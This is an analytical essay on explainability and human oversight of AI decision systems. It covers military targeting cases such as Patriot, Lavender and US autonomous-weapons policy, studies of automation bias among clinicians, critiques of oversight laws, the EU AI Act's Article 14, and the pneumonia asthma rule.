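None of these rules mentions models or requires an explanation. A commander's decision is judged on what he could reasonably have known at the time, so an honest mistake is not automatically a crime. Whether he needs to know why a model flagged a target depends on what he has to judge.

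If a model flags a tank, a commander can often send a drone to look, and then the model's reasons hardly matter. It is harder to check whether a person out of uniform belongs to an armed group, because a photograph can't show membership. The model may have flagged the person because of whom they phoned or where they slept, and a commander who doesn't know which cannot judge how strong the evidence is.

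An analyst cannot tell whether she has independently verified a model's output unless she knows what data the model used. If the model flags a man because of his phone records, and she confirms the flag by consulting the same records, she has only repeated the model's evidence. A list of the model's data sources may be enough for her to notice this, even without an explanation of how the model combined them.

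Knowing why the model flagged a target helps with only half of the proportionality judgement. It helps in assessing the military advantage, since killing an enemy commander usually brings a greater advantage than killing a guard. It gives little indication of how many civilians are in the building, so estimating that requires separate evidence.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly jets and killed all three men aboard. Programmers had written the classification rules, and the system used no machine learning.

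The first jet was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

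The symbol did not show why the system had chosen it. Patriot's criteria for such missiles covered weapons from all over the world, and the inquiry concluded that they should have been narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats and covered little about false alarms. Their communications equipment was still in transit, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if a real missile had been approaching.

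On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. US Central Command's investigation found that soldiers had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It counted nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, and criticised the system's heavy automation and the training of crews to trust its software. Because friendly flights so outnumbered missiles, even a rare error could be serious. A system that flagged all nine missiles and one friendly flight in 5,000 would produce about eight false alarms. Nearly half the alarms a crew saw would then be for friendly aircraft, even though the system was right about 99.98 per cent of friendly flights.

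An explanation such as "fast, descending, no reply to the query" might have led the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado to consider that it was a damaged aircraft coming in to land. The system's false-alarm rate would have been at least as useful to them, but an explanation of a single output does not include it. Patriot was opaque to its crew even though its engineers could read every rule. Having readable rules made the system easier to repair, because once investigators had identified the criteria that were too broad, someone could tighten them. A deep network may have no comparable rule to correct.

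### DARPA's attempt to build explanations for soldiers

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, including the programme's managers, reviewed it in *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021). DARPA wanted a system that could explain its reasons to users, show its strengths and weaknesses, and help them predict its behaviour. The agency had two kinds of user in mind: an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a model's alerts to pass on, and an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle and must later decide whether to use it again.

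Eleven teams built explanation methods and tested them on people, typically by comparing users who saw explanations with users who saw only the model's decisions. About 12,700 people took part, and about 10,800 of them did the experiments unsupervised, many online.

Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the model was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. The retrospective concludes that there is no universal solution.

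The finding about unusual cases is encouraging, since commanders most need to overrule a model in those cases, but the finding about effort is discouraging because the Patriot crew had only a minute to decide. Neither finding transfers easily to combat, because most participants were not soldiers under fire and nobody was trying to deceive the model or the person reading the explanation.

### Lavender

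In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described an Israeli targeting system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They alleged that:

- Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, and at one point marked as many as 37,000.
- The army had checked a sample of several hundred and found the system wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, but approved its use.
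- Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and did not have to examine the underlying intelligence or why the machine had chosen him.
- For a junior militant, the army allowed an attack to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the conditions of international law and military directives. The disagreement remains because outsiders have not been able to examine the system or the records of individual strikes.

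If the officers are right, an error rate of 10 per cent would mean about 3,700 wrongly marked people on a list of 37,000, though the army did not attack everyone on it. One alleged source of error was a phone that had passed from a Hamas member to someone else. A reviewer could not suspect this from a name and a score alone. She would need to see that the score depended on a phone, and have more than 20 seconds to ask who was using it now.

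### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that this wording is unchanged from the previous version and has been central to the US position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the Pentagon has left the phrase ambiguous in both versions.

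The phrase does not require a person to approve each target. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes definitions under which an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input, while a semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected. Officials can therefore argue that a commander exercised judgement when he chose where and when to activate an autonomous weapon.

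The Department of Defense directive calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that suits the possible consequences of a mistake. But those personnel could be engineers rather than commanders. Its general policy on the operator's display calls for clear controls and feedback on the system's status, but not for the reason a target was selected.

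The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and it requires a new review if the algorithm or the expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. It exempts some supervised systems from this approval if they defend a base against sudden attacks by missiles or other objects, which describes much of what Patriot does, but they still need realistic testing. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so it probably would not cover a program that only recommends people for officers to attack, as Lavender allegedly did, even if the officers approved nearly every recommendation.

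### What changed in 2026

On 5 June President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that orders the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and requires yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. Reports of the Pentagon's later plans for autonomous weapons do not mention a new text, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to the policy. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) expressed concern that a rapid update could shorten testing and limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

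The military revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes current practice as a human in the loop who initiates actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This reply is compatible with the doctrine because it concerns present systems, while the passage on AI initiating actions is about future ones.

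The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects in October. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises answers from one official on each project. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, four said the project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the sample is too small to represent all of the Pentagon's AI projects. But if nobody monitors a model, it could fail for months after an enemy learns to deceive it.

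On 30 September, Hegseth also announced a command for autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by October 2027, though creating it requires legislation.

### Who decides what a model may be used for

Knowledge about a military model is split between the company that trained and tested it and the military that will use it. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly that current frontier models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products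 in military contracts. A US appeals court has upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline listed beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

Anthropic's exception did not cover systems that help people choose targets. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post article, says that US forces used the company's chatbot to identify about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many analysts could have worked at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each target.

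NSPM-11 gives the government more control over such disputes. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that contracts must stop vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* reports that this requirement also covers material modifications. A commander has good reason to want this, because an unannounced update could change a model his staff had tested. But a company that found a dangerous fault might also have to wait for permission to fix it.

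### Whether unpredictable weapons should be banned

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It argues that an attacker who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot apply that law's rules of distinction or proportionality.

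UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relies on the Washington Post, reports that at UN talks in Geneva in September 2026, the two countries had a draft's requirements that weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably" removed. They also removed a duty for a person to verify targets identified by AI before a strike. Glavcom attributes the account to three people familiar with the closed sessions, who said the changes took about 15 hours on the last day.

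In November, member states of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that they left open whether it will be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions under the convention need consensus. The Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people.

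The alternative is to rely mainly on testing, as hospitals can with a black-box model. Directive 3000.09 takes a similar approach. It calls for tests, together with training and doctrine, to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated against an adaptive enemy. The US therefore requires its own weapons to be predictable in much the same sense that it reportedly would not accept in the UN draft.

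Rare errors are hard to rule out by testing. If a weapon wrongly attacks with probability p in each encounter, the chance of n independent encounters without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below one in a million, testers need about three million encounters without an error. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units in Iraq had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even at that error rate they could have shot down several jets. Simulations can supply millions of encounters, but they include only the tricks that their programmers thought of, and the programmers would probably not have thought of the Marines' cardboard box.

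The Red Cross's position concerns a weapon's effects, which people can sometimes predict without following the model's calculations, so it does not rule out every black box. A network that fires only at fast objects approaching a warship in an empty sea can do limited harm even when it is wrong, but near an airport the same network could kill hundreds of passengers. Directive 3000.09 also limits where and when a weapon can attack. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break it off or ask the operator for further input.

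## What a human in the loop can and cannot correct

Returning a weapon's decision to its operator assumes that the operator can judge the situation better than the software. Hospitals, banks and welfare offices make a similar assumption when they have a person review a model's output before it takes effect. How much that person can correct depends on when they can act and what evidence they have besides the output.

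### Approving, interrupting and reviewing afterwards

A loan officer who must sign every refusal is a human in the loop, since no refusal takes effect until she agrees. Her main problem is volume. If she handles 400 applications in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. Most of the model outputs she sees will be right, so signing can easily become a habit.

A supervisor whose system acts unless he stops it is often called a human on the loop. One person can supervise thousands of decisions an hour this way, but he can stop only what he notices in time. He may well notice a trading program that suddenly starts selling everything, but he is much less likely to notice one wrong refusal among hundreds that look the same.

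Someone who reviews decisions afterwards cannot prevent the first harm, but she can see how cases turned out and how the model performed across many of them. Doctors at the University of Michigan's hospital saw the Epic sepsis model's alerts one patient at a time. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, that they therefore could not judge how well the model worked across a population. Wong and colleagues could, because they had records of thousands of past hospital stays. Appeals are a weaker kind of later review because they correct mistakes only for people who complain.

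### What a reviewer needs

A person who approves each output needs information that the output does not contain. A radiologist can look at the scan, but a loan officer who sees only a score has nothing to compare it with. Access to the application form helps the officer less than it seems to, because if a clerk typed in the wrong debt, the officer and the model will both work from the same wrong figure.

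The human reviewer also needs the competence to judge the case, enough time to do it, and the authority to reject the model's recommendation. An agency can take away that authority without changing any rule, for instance by making staff justify in writing every decision that departs from the model, but none that follow it.

### When review improves on the model

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question and is right 90 per cent of the time. A reviewer sees every output. She overturns a share c of the model's wrong answers, and she mistakenly overturns a share w of its right ones. With only two possible answers, overturning a wrong one always gives the right one, so

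joint accuracy = 0.9(1 − w) + 0.1c.

Accuracy with the reviewer is higher than the model's own 0.9 only if 0.1c is greater than 0.9w, where c is the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects and w is the share of right answers the reviewer overturns. So c must be more than nine times w, because the model gives nine right answers for every wrong one and the reviewer therefore has nine times as many chances to introduce an error as to correct one. The table shows three reviewers who each overturn 5 per cent of the right answers.

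| Share of errors caught (c) | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 cases | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 45 | 90.5% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 45 | 88.5% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 45 | 86.0% |

The last reviewer has no useful evidence and overturns outputs at random. A reviewer without authority overturns nothing, so joint accuracy stays at 90 per cent.

A reviewer who always follows her own judgement and is right 80 per cent of the time corrects 80 per cent of the model's errors (c = 0.8) and wrongly overrules 20 per cent of its correct outputs (w = 0.2). Their joint accuracy is 80 per cent, the same as hers without the model. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can therefore improve on its accuracy only by overruling it selectively.

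A reviewer improves the results of a model with accuracy a only if c/w > a/(1 − a), where c is the share of the model's errors she corrects and w is the share of its right answers she changes to wrong ones. At 99 per cent accuracy, c must be more than 99 times w, so a reviewer who changes 5 per cent of the right answers to wrong ones makes the results worse even if she corrects every error.

The formula weights all mistakes equally, although some matter more to hospitals than others. If the second reviewer corrected 30 missed cancers and her 45 mistakes led to unnecessary follow-up scans, a hospital might accept the lower accuracy.

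### People and models together in 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The table gives the average differences in performance, measured in standard deviations.

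| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when people did better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI did better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI advice usually helped people, but when the AI was better than the people, they usually made its results worse. The losses came in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as doctors and loan officers often do. When people produced something open-ended, such as a text or picture, the average effect was slightly positive but not significantly different from zero.

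One team's experiments, which used the same design and equally accurate AIs, show that people can make an AI's answers either less or more accurate. In a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. For every 100 reviews, people therefore changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In a bird-identification task, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and people with the AI 90 per cent. People must therefore have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors, since (0.90 − 0.73)/0.27 = 0.63. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

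A comparison found no significant difference between experiments that gave people explanations and experiments that did not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Most of them also took place outside normal working conditions. Studies that randomly assign people to see explanations or not give better evidence of the explanations' effect.

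### When the advice is wrong

The share of errors that a reviewer catches depends heavily on automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured this bias in 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps determine the next step in a patient's care. A supposed AI system suggested a category first. Its suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

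The first two columns of figures below show the study's results. The last column applies the formula to the 40 later mammograms, for which 70 per cent of the suggestions were right.

| Radiologists | Right category after a right suggestion | Right category after a wrong suggestion | Implied overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
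| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Only the very experienced radiologists did better than they would have by accepting every suggestion, and their advantage was small. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could send healthy women for further tests. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study, includes images of the interface with a heat map, so the radiologists followed wrong advice even though they had a picture that seemed to help them check it.

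Sánchez warns against applying these percentages to real clinics. The study used no real AI, no patient's care depended on the answers, and a system in clinical use would be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. The study also compares how radiologists did after right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how accurate they would have been without suggestions. Its results still show that long experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

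A model can also mislead people by failing to flag a case. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. But the result matters for rules under which a person approves a model's alerts, because a reviewer who sees only the alerts cannot correct a missed case.

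In another experiment that Sánchez reports, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

If automation bias arises because reviewers cannot see how a model reached its output, an explanation should help them. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised study published in 2023. The 457 participants, who were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. Each saw two cases without AI, then three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also got heat maps of the chest X-rays as explanations.

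Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. In the study, adding heat maps to a biased model improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps might have helped somewhat or made things worse.

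The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heat map should have made the errors easy to spot, because it highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well outside the lungs. Yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. To benefit from such a map, a clinician has to realise that bone is irrelevant to pneumonia and doubt the model for that reason. She still has to make the diagnosis herself, because an 80-year-old with weak bones may also have pneumonia.

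*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with explanations in words. In the study, 101 American radiologists reviewed 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, and wrote their diagnoses in free text. A control group of 24 worked without AI, while the others got advice from GPT-4, a language model, in one of three formats.

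| Format of the advice | Radiologists | GPT-4 alone was right | Gain over control group (percentage points) | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

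The 12.2 points include the benefit of being told GPT-4's diagnosis. Compared with the group that got a diagnosis and little else, step-by-step reasoning added 7.2 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2. Part of that gap may come from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason also changed its answers, raising the number it got right from 15 to 16 of the 20 cases.

To remove this difference, Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Step-by-step reasoning then had no significant effect. This test leaves out the cases where the format mattered most, so it could easily miss a real benefit. A separate regression on the full data still favoured step-by-step reasoning after controlling for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct. The experiment therefore gives some evidence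 that reading the reasoning helps, but no firm estimate of how much.

Spitzer and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures support this only when that format is compared with a list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation, though GPT-4 was wrong on only four or five cases in those two formats. The list may have done harm by making radiologists less likely to consider a disease that was not on it.

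Rejecting a wrong diagnosis is also easier than finding the right one. In the step-by-step group, radiologists rejected about 70 per cent of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses and 6 to 9 per cent of its right ones. GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than every group of radiologists. With a = 0.8, the formula implies that c was below 4w, so the group replaced fewer than about 37 per cent of the wrong diagnoses with correct ones. In many of the other rejections, radiologists replaced one wrong diagnosis with another, which cannot happen on a yes-or-no task.

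Several differences could explain why the heat maps did so little in Jabbour's study and the written reasoning apparently did more. A heat map marks a place, and the reader has to guess how the model interpreted it. A radiologist can check a written claim about a lesion's shape against the scan. The claim can help her even if it does not accurately describe how GPT-4 reached its answer, since it may still be medically sound. Spitzer's participants were all specialists in reading scans, whereas Jabbour's had more general jobs. Jabbour's team also built a consistent bias into their models, while GPT-4 made its own mistakes. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, so it remains unclear which matters most.

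### Differences between clinicians

Averages can hide that an explanation helps one doctor and confuses another. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Each participant judged 65 images without help, then with a model's estimates, and then with the estimates and an explanation. The explanation matched parts of the image with parts of training images, as the bird network described earlier did.

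The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates and to 14.3 with the explanations. The drop from 15.7 to 14.3 was not significant, and some participants did worse with explanations than without. After seeing explanations, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent, while another's fell from 97 to 69 per cent.

Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to be those whose estimates improved. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who these participants would be, so a hospital could not have chosen them in advance. Explanations made participants slightly more confident but did not significantly increase their trust in the model.

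Nicolson and colleagues also measured what they call appropriate reliance, which is how often each participant relied on the model when it was closer to the truth and ignored it when it was further away. It rose from 65.8 per cent to 69.2 per cent with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. In the final stage, participants ignored the model when it was better (under-reliance) significantly more often than they relied on it when it was worse (over-reliance). This helps explain why participants using the model were less accurate than the model alone, which had an average error of 9.4 days.

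With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The participants were also working outside their training, because sonographers normally measure a fetus instead of judging its age by eye. Everyone completed the stages in the same order, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several studies, explanations that used examples or named concepts were associated with both better decisions and better opinions of the system. Attribution maps more often improved opinions, but their effect on decisions was less clear. The reviewers call this evidence methodologically fragile, and many of the studies' measures of "trust" would rise even if clinicians came to trust a bad model.

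### Tasks that people can check

The best results come from tasks where a person can check the output quickly. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI, which suggests that the system did not miss a larger number of dangerous tumours. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it cannot show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists corrected.

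GPT-4 was much less help to physicians who had to work through complex cases from scratch. In a trial with 50 doctors, the median score was 76 per cent for those with access to it and 74 per cent for those without. The model alone scored 92 per cent. Sánchez suggests that the doctors gained little because the model's answers were hard to check. A radiologist can look at the spot the AI has marked, but checking a full diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. He presents this as a hypothesis because the trial did not test it.

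Training people to be careful may not be enough. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI were given advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those whose advice was unaltered. The course may still have reduced the effect of the errors, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

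Routine use of AI can also weaken the skills that reviewers need. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists began using AI to find growths in the bowel. In the three months before, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they performed without AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and nobody knows whether the decline lasted. If the doctors' skill did decline, they would have been less able to find growths when the AI failed.

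### Green's case against oversight rules

Such results are awkward for governments that permit risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents of this kind. His argument runs as follows:

1. Oversight rules allow agencies to use algorithms in serious decisions because a person is supposed to catch mistakes and bias.
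2. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably do this.
3. The rules therefore leave the harms in place while making the algorithms look safe enough to adopt.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the seller can blame the official who approved the output.

Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable at all, and to show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the system. He thinks adding a person should not make an algorithm acceptable if it violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, but he does not conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide alone.

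The second premise is too broad if it covers every task. People improved greatly on the AI in the bird experiment, and the pooled results show gains whenever people were the better judges. However, these results support Green's demand for evidence, because an agency cannot know in advance which kind of task it has. He could also point out that agencies often adopt algorithms because they predict better than officials do, and people's corrections did the most harm in that situation.

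There may be reasons other than accuracy to involve a person. A welfare official can listen to a claimant and notice circumstances the form does not cover, and Green himself accepts that fair treatment sometimes requires this kind of judgement. But an official who has 72 seconds and sees only a score cannot exercise it, so this reason applies only to forms of review that meet the conditions described earlier.

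Green's own remedy also has a drawback, because officials keep making decisions without the algorithm, and making mistakes, while an agency collects evidence and waits for approval. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI usually did better than people alone, even when they did worse than the AI alone. An agency that compared supervised use only with a perfect system could therefore reject an improvement, so a fair comparison has to include the decisions the agency makes now.

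### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU has written human oversight into law for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
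- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse an output;
- stop it with a button or a similar procedure.

The article requires oversight measures that match a system's risks and degree of autonomy, but it does not require a person to approve every output. A supervisor with a stop button could therefore be enough for some systems. The main exception is remote biometric identification, for example by face recognition, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

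A second check helps most if the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 40 per cent of false matches. If their errors are independent, both confirm only 16 per cent, but if they look at the same blurred picture and are fooled by the same resemblance, both could confirm the same 40 per cent.

Green's criticism applies only partly to Article 14. The Act presents oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after developers have met its other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy, so a developer cannot use a human reviewer to excuse a bad model. But the article sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch and no method for measuring it. The trial with 44 trained physicians gives little reason to expect that awareness of automation bias will prevent it.

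*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper, objects that the Act's duty to support awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce and falls mainly on developers, although the bias also depends on people's work setting. Article 26 requires the organisation using a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Only the hospital or bank using the system can give its staff enough time to act on a warning that the developer puts on the screen.

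These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them shortly before that date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, including credit scoring. For systems built into products that EU safety law regulates, they apply from 2 August 2028.

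## How a causal model explains a prediction

A doctor who reviews a model's output usually has to decide how to treat the patient. But the model predicts what happens to similar patients under the care they normally get, which can differ greatly from what would happen if the doctor changed that care. If she confuses the two, more time, more authority or a faithful explanation of the model will not help her.

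### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate program in the same project produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

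The rule correctly described the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that kept asthmatics alive.

The project team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, although nobody could read it in them. The team knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the features, but rejected the networks because it could not tell what other patterns of this kind remained. For example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also got more intensive treatment. The team instead chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, but whose weights a person could correct by hand.

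Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with ten interaction terms on 14,199 patients from the project, about 11 per cent of whom had died. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest. The model again predicted a lower risk of death for asthmatics. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

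They could spot these patterns because the model was readable, but they needed to know how hospitals treat asthmatics to see why the asthma pattern was dangerous. They acknowledge that such a model is not causal and that experts have to work out the causes themselves.

### The same pattern with invented numbers

Suppose a hospital has treated 2,000 pneumonia patients, half of them with asthma. It sent 90 per cent of the asthmatics to intensive care, but only 10 per cent of the others.

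| Deaths | Intensive care | Ward bed | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 36 of 900 (4%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |
| Without asthma | 5 of 100 (5%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 95 of 1,000 (9.5%) |
| All patients | 41 of 1,000 (4.1%) | 110 of 1,000 (11%) | 151 of 2,000 (7.55%) |

A model whose only input is whether a patient has asthma would predict a risk of death of 5.6 per cent for asthmatics and 9.5 per cent for the others. These predictions are accurate as long as the hospital keeps treating patients as before. If the hospital put everyone on the ward, and the patients already there are typical, 20 per cent of the asthmatics and 10 per cent of the others would die.

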